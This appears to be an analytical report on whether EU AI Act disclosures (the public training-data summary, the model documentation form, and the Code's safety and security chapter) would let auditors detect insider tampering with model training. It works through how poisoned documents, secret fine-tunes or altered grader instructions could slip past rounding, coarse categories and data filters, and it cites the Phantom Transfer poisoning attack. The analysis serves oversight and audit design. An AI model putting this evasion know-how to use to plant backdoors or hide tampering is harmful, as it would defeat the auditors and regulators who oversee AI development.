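Open Future had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and criticised the AI Office for choosing broad ranges. Precise figures would help an auditor a little. If a provider declared 12.4 trillion tokens but had logged 12.9 trillion, the auditor could ask about the difference. But no provider would give figures precise enough to reveal 250 documents.

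### Graders and training environments

The template mentions reinforcement learning in two places. Feedback from an AI model counts as synthetic data, so a provider should name the model that produced it if that model is on the market. Data that people generate for reinforcement learning belongs under "other sources", along with human labels. A provider that filled in both fields carefully would reveal that it used AI and human feedback, and perhaps which model produced the AI feedback.

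The developer would not have to disclose the instructions it gave the grading model about what to reward. The same model can give very different scores depending on its instructions, so an insider could change the training by adding one sentence to them, and every answer in the summary, including the name of the grading model, would still be true.

The template does not mention graders made of ordinary code. When a program scores a model's solution to a coding task by running tests, neither a person nor another AI model produces the score, so neither field seems to apply. The model's own attempts probably fall outside the synthetic-data section too, because that section covers training on the outputs of "another AI model". An earlier checkpoint could arguably count as another model, but the notice does not address this.

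The template also has no field for training environments, the simulated software or workplaces in which a model practises tasks. The tasks are arguably training data, and some providers mention them. Anthropic lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning among its types of text. OpenAI reports that experienced professionals created data representing real-world knowledge work. Neither company describes a grader or an environment, and the template did not require them to.

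### Updates and shared summaries

If a provider trains a released model further, it must update the summary when the new data changes what the summary should contain. It must do so every six months, or sooner if the change is "materially significant", which the Commission does not define numerically.

Suppose an engineer secretly fine-tunes a released model in January on 10,000 examples from a vendor, and the provider has already reported data from vendors. The size range, categories and named datasets would all stay the same, so the provider might have nothing to update in January or July, even if it knew about the fine-tune.

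A provider can publish one summary for several models if their summaries would be identical and it specifies which models the summary covers. The template is coarse enough that quite different models can meet this condition. For example, two models could have identical summaries even if one was trained on 11 trillion tokens and the other on 40 trillion, and they used different graders.

When a provider bases a new version on a model already on the market and the two need different summaries, it can report only the added data and link to the original model's summary. An auditor could follow these links back through earlier releases, but they would skip any model the company never released. They would also identify models only by name, so the auditor could not determine from the links which weights file the provider started from.

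OpenAI went further with its summary for GPT-6 Astra, stating that its disclosures about the types and quantities of data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The company dated the summary 2 September 2026, one day before the model reached the EU market, so for later releases it was describing training that may not have happened yet. The description could still prove accurate because the ranges are so wide, but an auditor could not use it to establish what went into any particular release.

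### What providers have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz developed a way to grade the summaries before most large developers had published any. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), breaks the template down into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives contact details. An evaluator scores each check as 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights it by importance. The results feed into an overall transparency score, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and an overall usefulness score, which combines accessibility and comprehension.

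By January 2026 the researchers had found only five documents to grade. One evaluator scored each of them and a second verified the scores.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
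| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft had not labelled its Phi-4 document a public summary, but the researchers graded it because its structure was so similar to one. In answer to a question about public data, the company wrote that it follows all laws on personal information.

As the researchers intended, these grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not auditability. Bria AI trained only on licensed data and scored 100% for transparency about private data, but the template requires hardly any information about licensed data, so an auditor would learn almost nothing about Bria's inputs from its answer. The evaluators also worked from the documents alone, so a well-written false summary could have scored well.

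The large developers were slow to publish summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quoted Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which listed broad categories such as synthetic data and data from Google's own workforce. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries. They suspected that these companies were exploiting the year between the start of the duty and the start of enforcement. They argued that well-funded companies could produce good summaries, since small teams had done so.

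Later counts fit their explanation. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had counted 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after enforcement began (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the count in its *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have each published at least one summary, as have the Chinese developers DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, but coverage is still incomplete. The Lab lists 46 models that it believes need a summary and for which it found none, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. It found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. The Lab may have missed some summaries, since it had to search for them without an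 official register.

The AI Accountability Lab has evaluated models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Mistral, and none scored above C+ for transparency. In the Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI's summary scored 92.7% for transparency about synthetic and other data but only 34.7% for transparency about private datasets.

Some providers also give less than the template requires. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't list them either, and instead describes kinds of sites, such as academic repositories and government resources. Anthropic describes kinds of sites too, and adds that its data includes domains ending in .com, .org and .net.

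The Lab also found that most providers do not state which version of Common Crawl they used. The archive's publisher regularly releases new versions, each with different pages, so an auditor cannot determine from the name alone which documents a provider could have downloaded.

The 3% rule lets a reader check one of OpenAI's answers with arithmetic. The company ticked text, images, video and audio for public datasets, but the only large dataset it named is text from Common Crawl. If none of the public image datasets exceeded 3% of the public image data, there must have been at least 34 of them, and the same goes for video and audio. Either OpenAI used that many public datasets for each modality, or its list is incomplete. An outsider cannot tell which, but an auditor with access to the company could ask.

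Changes to a summary are also difficult to track. The template has a field for the summary's version, with links to earlier versions. When the Lab evaluated the summary for GPT-5.5 in July, it recorded 26 June as the date of the last update. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is now dated 29 July but is still marked as version 1. The change may have been trivial, but a reader would have to compare the document with the Lab's archived copy to find out.

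### Would longer lists help?

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) recounts that supporters of data disclosure have long compared it to the nutrition facts on food packaging. Disclosure does little against tampering, just as a food label can tell a shopper that a biscuit contains flour and sugar but not whether a worker added something else to the dough.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that more detailed lists would be enough even for ordinary accountability. Disclosure rules, including California's separate training-data law AB 2013, can reveal what a dataset contains but not why or how the company chose it. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run web crawlers, but outsiders do not know what determines which pages the crawlers collect first.

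Orr's argument is mainly about whose data companies use and whose interests they protect, but it also applies to tampering. If a developer had to record why it added a dataset or changed a filter, a reviewer could question those reasons, though an insider could invent plausible ones.

Orr also cites research which found that companies tend to document a messy, improvised process as a tidy story after the event. An auditor should worry about this even if nobody intends to deceive. Someone who writes up a training run months later may leave out a crash, a restart or a last-minute replacement of some files as too minor to mention, although these are the moments when an insider could most easily have interfered.

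### The summary against the eight requirements

The table below assumes a provider fills in every required field completely and truthfully, which most have not done. "Partly" means an auditor could use some of the content as a starting point. "Barely" means a related field exists but would be of little use as evidence.

| Requirement | What a complete summary contains | What an auditor would still need | Met? |
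|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Model version, release date, any base model on the EU market, data from all stages | A list of all training runs, the hash of the released weights, unreleased base models | Partly |
| Inputs | Categories of data, large public datasets, top crawled domains, some of the models that wrote training data | A manifest of files with hashes, filters, proportions and training order | Partly |
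| Code and settings | Nothing | Code version, configuration, libraries, random seeds | No |
| Feedback | Whether AI or people gave feedback, names of grading models on the market | Grader code and instructions, with every version; attempts and scores | Barely |
| Lineage | A link from a modified model to the summary of its base model | Hashes that connect every checkpoint to the next | Barely |
| Authorisation | The provider's contact details | Signed approvals, access logs | No |
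| Timing of records | Date of the last update, latest date of data collection | Records sealed before and during training | Barely |
| Access to evidence | Nothing for auditors | The right to choose and test records, interview staff and replay steps | No |

"Partly" seems a fairer score for inputs than "barely", because the summary's categories cover every type of data and an auditor could use the names of the models that generated synthetic data to decide where to look next. An auditor who considers replay essential might still reasonably choose "barely", since nobody could replay a single training step from a summary.

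The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary and does not cover auditors. The AI Office can verify whether a provider filled in the template correctly. It has been investigating compliance, according to Euractiv reporting that the AI Accountability Lab cites. But the Commission states that the Office will not check whether a provider used specific content, so even the Office's review of a summary is unlikely to reveal a few hundred doctored files.

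A provider could disclose more than the template requires by using the space for voluntary comments in each section. For instance, it could publish a single hash of its entire data manifest, which would commit it to the manifest's contents without revealing them. The hash would not prove that the manifest was complete.

The summary would be more useful to an auditor who had already obtained the developer's internal records, because the auditor could test its public claims against them. For example, OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. If the logs showed that training had started from an older model's weights, that statement would be false, whoever was responsible. A provider that fails to publish a compliant summary risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

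## The EU model documentation form

The public summary covers little besides training data. Providers describe the training itself in a confidential document. Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act (current wording in the European Commission's *Article 53*) requires them to draw up technical documentation of each model, including its training and testing process, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Article 53(1)(b) requires them to give a smaller set of information to downstream providers. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information for downstream providers.

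The Model Documentation Form combines the two lists. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), which includes the form, presents it as a user-friendly way to compile the information in one place. Oliver and Bommasani led the group that drafted the chapter. In Measure 1.1, signatories promise to have documented everything listed in the form by the time they place a model on the market, though they may use a different format.

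According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, the legislators wanted proportionate transparency for downstream providers. A fairly short description can provide that.

### Who receives which fields

Crosses beside each field of the *Model Documentation Form* show who is meant to receive the information. The table covers the fields that matter most to an auditor. The word counts are only recommendations.

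| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | 400 words | 400 words | Nothing |
| Decision rationale | 200 words | 200 words | Nothing |
| How data was obtained and selected | 300 words | 300 words | Nothing |
| Scope and main characteristics of data | 200 words | 200 words | Nothing |
| Data curation | 300 words | 300 words | 300 words |
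| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | 400 words | 400 words | Nothing |
| Measures to detect biases | 200 words | 200 words | Nothing |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
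| Model authenticity | Evidence such as a hash, where available | Same | Nothing |
| Model dependencies | Names and versions | Same | Same |

Downstream providers should receive their part of the form without asking. The AI Office has to request its part, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for items strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office, under the same necessity test. A provider could therefore complete the form and lawfully never show anyone its description of the training.

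The Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler takes them as a sign that the Office expects providers to have their documentation ready.

Independent auditors are not among the form's recipients. The authorities must keep what they receive confidential, so an auditor would have to get the form from the provider. The Transparency chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the information, but does not require it.

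Downstream providers get very little information about training. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on a model and notices that the chatbot keeps recommending one company's products. The bank's part of the form would contain a description of how the provider cleaned its data and some ticked boxes for the kinds of data used. The bank could request more, and signatories promise to reply within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. But they only have to provide what the bank needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, and they can protect their trade secrets.

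### What the written answers would contain

In the training process field, the provider describes the main stages, the techniques, the key design choices and what the training optimises for. The form includes a sample answer of about 80 words, in which the model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next word in a single pass over a large body of text. The provider then trains it on a dataset of human preferences in ten passes. The optimiser in the sample is Adam, a common method for computing the adjustments to the weights.

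An auditor could use an answer like this to look for missing stages. If the training logs showed a third stage, the description would be incomplete. But the sample doesn't specify a dataset, code version, checkpoint or learning rate.

A frontier model's training is also far more complicated than the sample. If a developer had 20 stages, restarts and merges to describe, the recommended 400 words would allow 20 words for each. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), from March 2025, suggested only 200 words, with a separate field for the relevance of different parameters. The final version merged the two fields and doubled the length.

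The field covers reinforcement learning better than the public summary does, because the provider has to explain what the training optimises for. For example, the provider might write that a grading model rewards correct and helpful answers. But like the summary, this explanation would probably not reveal an insider's change to the grader's instructions.

In the decision rationale field, the provider explains how and why it made its key design choices. This partly provides the record of reasons that Orr found missing from disclosure rules. However, an insider's late addition of a small dataset would probably not count as a key choice, and the provider does not have to state who made a decision or when.

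The field on how the provider obtained and selected data may reveal more than the public summary. It covers the models and methods used to generate synthetic data, with no exception for unreleased models, so OpenAI would presumably have to describe the internal models it left unnamed in its summary for GPT-6 Astra. The field also covers data selection for any purpose, whereas the summary leaves out selection meant to make a model more capable.

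The provider describes in general terms, under data curation, how it cleaned and transformed the data. It could truthfully write that a quality filter removed poor web pages, even if an insider had loosened the filter to let chosen pages through.

Data poisoning fits best in the field on unsuitable sources. The field's examples are illegal content, intimate images shared without consent, and unlawfully processed personal data, but the list is explicitly open-ended. A provider that screens its data for planted documents could describe the screening here. A provider that does no screening does not have to say so, because the field covers only methods the provider uses.

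The recommended lengths of the seven written answers on training and data add up to 2,000 words, or about four pages. That is enough for an official to understand roughly how a company made its model, but too little for anyone to repeat a training step.

### What the rounded numbers can hide

The form's numbers are much more precise than the ranges in the public summary. If someone added 5 trillion undeclared tokens to a dataset of 12 trillion, the correct figure would rise from 1.2 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^13. An official could spot the difference by comparing the form with the provider's logs.

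Rounding can hide smaller additions. A reported 1.5 × 10^13 tokens could be anything from 1.45 × 10^13 to 1.55 × 10^13, a range of 1 trillion tokens, which is 4 million times the size of the 250 poisoned documents in the earlier example. National authorities see only one significant figure, so a reported 3 × 10^13 covers a range of 10 trillion tokens.

The same reasoning applies to compute. A reported 2.4 × 10^25 operations covers everything from 2.35 × 10^25 to 2.45 × 10^25, a span of 10^24. To convert this into training data, one can use a rule of thumb from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

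C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D the number of training tokens. The rule works for large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. A dense model with 70 billion parameters needs about 6 × 7 × 10^10 = 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token, so 10^24 operations are enough to train it on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The declaration could omit that much training without changing the reported figure.

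An insider would need far less compute. Fine-tuning the same model once on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 4.2 × 10^18 operations. Roughly 240,000 such runs would fit within the rounding.

Estimation errors can be larger still. The Commission's guidelines accept a 30% error margin when providers estimate whether a model has crossed one of the Act's compute thresholds. For 2.4 × 10^25 operations, that is 7.2 × 10^24 in either direction, or about 17 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model. The form has no error margin of its own, and providers must describe how they measured or estimated the figure. But many will probably reuse the estimate they made for the thresholds, in which case the second digit may carry very little information.

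The guidelines also let providers leave some compute out of the threshold estimate, including compute used to train reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. If a provider counts compute the same way in the form, an insider could retrain a reward model without changing the reported figure.

The numbers are more useful together. Suppose a provider reports a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and 2.4 × 10^25 operations. One pass over that data would take only about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The rest could come from repeated passes, reinforcement learning, generating synthetic data, or a training run that the provider did not describe. The AI Office could ask the provider to explain the difference.

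The Office could also check the reported compute against the reported hardware use. The Commission estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With the values in its worked examples (989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip, at 50% utilisation), 200,000 chip-days give about 8.5 × 10^24 operations. Since providers report chip-days to one significant figure, the true result could be anywhere from 6.4 × 10^24 to 10.7 × 10^24. The Office could therefore detect a large undeclared run this way, but not a small fine-tune.

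Both checks have limits. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, but the form has a field only for the total number. Even exact counts of tokens and operations would not reveal that an insider had replaced 250 documents with 250 poisoned ones of the same length, because the counts would stay the same.

### Why a hash does not reveal a model's origin

The "model authenticity" field sounds as though it directly addresses process integrity. The provider uses it to enter any available evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity. The form's two examples are a secure hash, if the provider distributes the model's files, and a web address, if it runs the model as a service.

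A hash is computed only from the finished file, so it identifies the model but does not show how the weights were produced. If an engineer secretly fine-tunes a model before release, the provider will compute the hash from the altered weights. Anyone who checks the hash will correctly confirm that they have the released model, but the check will not reveal the fine-tuning.

An auditor could still use the hash to detect whether the file was swapped after the provider recorded the hash. The hash could also be the last entry in a lineage record, but many providers compress a model's weights before release, which gives the released file a different hash from the final checkpoint. An auditor would then need a record of the compression to connect the two.

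For a model that runs as a service, the field may not identify the product, because the provider can replace the weights on its servers and keep the same web address. This affects the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which customers use through the companies' own services or those of cloud partners.

Since the field covers provenance, a provider could use it to give much better evidence, such as a signed record in the SLSA format that lists the hashes of the data, code, starting checkpoint and released weights. But the words "where available" mean that a provider without such a record does not have to create one.

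### Which earlier models count

In the dependencies field, a provider names any general-purpose models already on the market that it modified or fine-tuned to make the new one. If it started from an unreleased model, it writes "N/A". The third draft by Oliver and Bommasani was broader, covering every other general-purpose model that the new one built upon. Providers would have attached or linked to the documentation for each, or stated that it was not accessible. An auditor could have used those links to trace which earlier models a model was built from.

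Even the names in the final version may be incomplete. A developer that trains a new model on an older model's outputs has arguably not modified the older model, so it might mention the older model only in its description of synthetic data.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, which sets the starting point for the documentation. The lifecycle includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. A secret fine-tune six months after release would therefore fall within the process the provider has to document. Small experimental runs before the main run would not, even if an insider used one to prepare poisoned data.

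This approach also lets a provider cover several released versions in one form. The provider lists the versions by name but does not have to describe the training of each one separately. An auditor examining one version might not be able to tell which of the described stages were used to train it.

### An intact record of a false account

In Measure 1.3, signatories promise to control the documented information for quality and integrity, to retain it as evidence of compliance, and to protect it from unintended alterations. These commitments secure the integrity of the record, so that the archived document remains the one the provider wrote. Process integrity concerns the model, and it can be missing entirely even when the record is intact.

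For example, suppose an engineer secretly adds poisoned documents to the training data, and a colleague who doesn't know about them later fills in the form. The form's description of the training will be false, and it will still be false ten years later, even if the provider stores the form securely and nobody alters it.

Signatories must update the documentation when relevant information changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after placing the model on the market. In the third draft, the ten years ran from the model's withdrawal. For a model on sale from 2026 to 2029, the change moves the end of the period from 2039 to 2036. Ten years from release is probably long enough, given how quickly companies replace their models.

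A bigger problem for an auditor is that Measure 1.1 covers only the documentation, not the records behind it. A provider could keep every version of its form but delete the training logs, data lists and old graders soon after release without breaking this commitment. An auditor in 2030 could then read the form but would have no records to check it against.

The protection against "unintended" alterations also does little to stop senior insiders. If an executive orders staff to rewrite an old version, the company could claim that it intended the change. Until the AI Office requests a copy, there may be none outside the company to compare with the rewritten version. Providers could easily solve this by publishing a hash of each version on the day they complete it. The chapter encourages providers to follow established protocols and technical standards but does not specify any.

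Old versions could still help an auditor. If the first version described two stages of fine-tuning and a later one described three, the auditor could ask when the extra stage took place and who approved it.

### Whether the statute would allow more detail

The form calls for a "general description" of the training process. Annex XI is more demanding in places. Point 2 requires a "detailed description" of the elements of the model and "relevant information" about its development, including the design specifications of the training process and the methods and techniques used.

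Lawyers could disagree about whether a general description is enough. "Detailed" applies grammatically to the elements of the model, so a provider could argue that it only has to give relevant information about training. What counts as relevant then depends on what the information is for. A downstream provider does not need to know which version of the code ran in week six, but the AI Office, which has to supervise providers, might well need to know this to check whether their account is true.

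Other parts of the law favour more detail. Annex XI lists compute, training time and "other relevant details related to the training", but the form has no field for these other details. A list of all training runs, with dates and restarts, would fit that description well. The annex also sets a minimum and requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", whereas the form recommends 400 words on training for small and frontier models alike. The form also has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53(1)(a) expressly includes them. Providers of models with systemic risk must document their evaluations under the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

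The statute would therefore probably allow a form that included code versions, a list of runs, and hashes of the data manifest and graders. Annex XI concerns descriptions and information, so it would be harder to argue that it covers the data and graders themselves, which an auditor would also need.

The Commission can also change the requirements without new legislation by Parliament and the Council. Article 53(5) lets it set methods of measurement and calculation, particularly for compute and energy use, to allow "comparable and verifiable documentation". Article 53(6) lets it amend Annexes XI and XII in light of technological developments. More efficient methods of replaying training, such as Liu and Sharma's, might count as such a development.

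### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. According to the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires large companies to obtain a separate licence. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model or offers it only on its own website, which carries advertisements.

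The exemption can cover fairly large models. By the Commission's rule of thumb, a provider could train a dense model with 70 billion parameters on almost 24 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk.

The legislators reasoned that open-source models are already highly transparent. That reasoning makes sense for a company that wants to build on a model, since it can download and test the weights, but the weights do not reveal how the developer produced them. The Commission observes that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, so these providers must still publish a summary of that data. Donaghy and colleagues published enough for anyone to replay Open-1B's pre-training, but the exemption does not require this.

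The exemption can also leave a gap in the documentation of later models. If a company modifies someone else's model extensively enough to become a provider, it has to document only the modification. If the original model was exempt, its training process may be entirely undocumented, and a backdoor in the original could carry over into the new model.

### The form against the eight requirements

The ratings below mean the same as those in the table for the public summary. They assume that a provider completes every field truthfully and that an auditor obtains the AI Office's version of the form.

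| Requirement | What a completed form contains | What an auditor would still need | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Main training stages, released versions, modified models that were on the market | A list of all runs, unreleased base models | Partly |
| Inputs | Rounded number of data points, methods of selection and curation, models that generated data | A manifest with hashes, proportions and training order | Partly |
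| Code and settings | General description of techniques and the relevance of parameters | Code version, configuration, libraries, random seeds | Barely |
| Feedback | What the training optimises for, how people or models labelled data | Every version of the graders and their instructions; attempts and scores | Partly |
| Lineage | Hash of the released weights if available, names of some earlier models | Hashes that connect every checkpoint to the next | Barely |
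| Authorisation | Reasons for key design choices | Signed approvals, access logs | No |
| Timing of records | Dated versions, kept for ten years | Records sealed before and during training | Barely |
| Access to evidence | A written account for the AI Office on request | The right to choose and test records, interview staff and replay steps | Barely |

The rating for feedback is the most debatable. A provider could describe months of reinforcement learning in two sentences, and that answer would deserve "barely". But a careful answer would tell an auditor which kinds of grader to request, so "partly" seems fairer.

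The completed form covers the whole process from pre-training to release, but only as a general description of the main stages. A developer could meet the form's requirements and still omit a small round of fine-tuning. To use a developer's declaration in an audit, the auditor would therefore first have to obtain a fuller one that listed every run, so that any missing run would count as a misstatement.

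## Risk and security reporting for the most capable models in the EU

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires providers to check their training data for tampering, as part of a measure against insider threats. Neither the public summary nor the documentation form requires providers to look for tampering. The chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, covers only models with systemic risk, which its drafters assumed about 5 to 15 providers would have.

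Signatories of the chapter write two main documents. A Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report describes a particular model, its risks and what the company did about them.

### What the Model Report contains

Under Measure 7.1, the provider gives a high-level description of the model and its development, including the training method and data. It also explains how these differ from those of its other models on the market. The measure sets no minimum length. Providers may also refer to documents that the AI Office already has, so a provider that had sent the Office its documentation form could point to the form's 400 words on training.

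The Model Report covers some things that the form leaves out. The provider describes the versions of the model that it uses internally as well as those it sells, and states whether it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If someone later found a hidden loyalty in the model, the AI Office could ask which other models the provider had used it to build or test.

The provider also outlines the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. This outline is useful to an auditor because the provider writes it before the training happens. If the plan mentioned no further reinforcement learning but the logs showed a month of it, the auditor could ask who decided on the change. The discrepancy would not prove anything by itself. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, includes a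 recital under which such plans remain subject to change.

The provider's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. An official can therefore read what the model wrote and judge the results independently. The Code does not require samples of training files, grader scores or log entries.

Providers also have wide freedom in how they report. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that differences in methods, baselines and formats make biological risk evaluations hard to compare. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) objects that providers make important judgements, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. The description of training has the same weakness, because "high-level" is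 too vague to serve as an audit criterion.

### The model specification and the system prompt

The Model Report must also specify how the provider intends the model to behave. This includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and its system prompt (the text it receives before a conversation starts).

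Chan (2026) argued in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the specification is meant to help the AI Office judge whether the provider's safety measures suit the model's risks. On this reading, the provider has to include every detail that could significantly affect those risks, as well as the system prompts of all its own products that use the model.

An auditor could check the graders against a detailed specification. Chan notes that some providers use written principles to shape a model's behaviour during training. If the specification requires political neutrality but a grader's instructions reward praise of the company's owner, the two conflict. However, the provider does not have to submit the grader's instructions, so only someone with access to them could make the comparison.

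The system prompt helps an auditor narrow down the cause of odd behaviour. Anyone who can edit the prompt can make a model favour a person or company without training it. If the behaviour continues after the auditor removes the prompt, the cause is probably in the weights or in other software around the model. Chan suggests comparing the submitted prompts with those that outsiders have extracted from the products, though the extracted versions may be unreliable. In March 2026, xAI published its prompts and Anthropic published those for its web and mobile apps, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not publish theirs.

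### Delivery, updates and records on request

Under Measure 7.7, providers give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Because the Office then has a copy, the provider cannot later change the original account unnoticed. This is an advantage over the documentation form, which may never leave the company.

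A provider acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. The interim version covers the reasons for accepting the model's risks and any major changes in the risk landscape, but not the training or the security measures. A model could be on sale for three weeks before the Office receives the provider's account of how it was trained.

Providers must update the report when something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. They also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and add a dated log of changes. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model. An engineer's secret fine-tune would probably not lead to an update, because the provider can't report a change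 it doesn't know about.

Measure 10.2 requires providers to publish a summary of their report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the risk assessment results and the safety and security measures at a high level, and it need not mention training. An outside auditor would have to ask the provider for the full report.

Measure 10.1 also requires the provider to prepare detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into products, its evaluations and its safety measures, and to keep them for at least ten years after release. The AI Office can request these documents. They don't have to cover training, so the AI Office can get a detailed account of how the provider tested a model, but the chapter entitles it only to a high-level account of how the provider made it.

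The AI Office might overcome this by treating controls on training as safety measures. Chan argues that processes to prevent unauthorised changes to the system prompt could count as safety measures, because those changes could add to systemic risk. The same argument would apply to controls on who can edit a grader.

Providers must also keep track of their processes, measures and key decisions on systemic risk, but they may wait for a request before compiling this information. In a recital of the Code about serious incidents, Samwald and colleagues warn that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of an incident, so they want providers to start keeping records beforehand. This is just as good a reason to keep training logs and old graders, but the Code does not require providers to keep either.

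### Who counts as an insider

The chapter's glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and also includes accidental leaks. Its examples include "senior management" and senior researchers. This definition is close to what an auditor of process integrity would need, because it covers the people who can overrule the company's security staff.

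The word "hostile" leaves some doubt about who is covered. An engineer who takes a bribe to plant a backdoor is clearly hostile to the company, but a chief executive who orders staff to make the model favour the company's owner might call that company policy. The glossary's list continues with "other disgruntled employees", which suggests that the drafters may have been thinking more of managers with a grievance against the company than of managers who control it.

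Under Measure 6.1, each provider sets a Security Goal that identifies the attackers it intends to protect against, which must include insiders. The glossary defines a typical outside attacker as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. It gives no comparable measure of an insider's skill or authority, so a provider could set a goal of protecting only against careless junior staff and still say that it covers insiders.

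*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. It recommends sending details of the defences mainly to regulators, in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit this information. Keeping the details from most staff makes sense, but senior managers probably know them already.

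### What counts as checking the data

Appendix 4.4 lists four measures against insiders. Providers run background checks, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere. They also check the training data "for indications of tampering" to reduce the risk that someone sabotages training.

The Code does not define what counts as a check. A provider could read a small sample of files, run an automated filter over everything, or compare the files with a list of approved hashes. All three would fit the wording, but they would catch very different things.

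Filters have to be extremely accurate to stop poisoning. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) gives the example of a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, an outside attacker would need to plant about 250,000 for 250 to get through. At 1,150 tokens each, they would total about 287 million tokens, or 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion. An insider who can add files after filtering needs only 250.

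Some poisoned data also shows no visible signs of tampering. IAPS describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Comparing hashes would be a more reliable way to detect an insider's changes to approved files, because it does not depend on recognising what is wrong with them. It would not catch a file that was poisoned before approval.

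The Code also does not specify who performs the check, how often, or on how much of the data. The engineer who assembled a dataset could also check it. The provider could check the data once, before training, and miss anything added later.

The check would leave some record, because the Model Report has to describe all the provider's security measures and the provider must be able to show the AI Office that it follows them. But the report would only have to describe the procedure. The Code does not require the provider to identify the files that staff checked, the tool they used or the files they rejected, so an auditor could not repeat the check.

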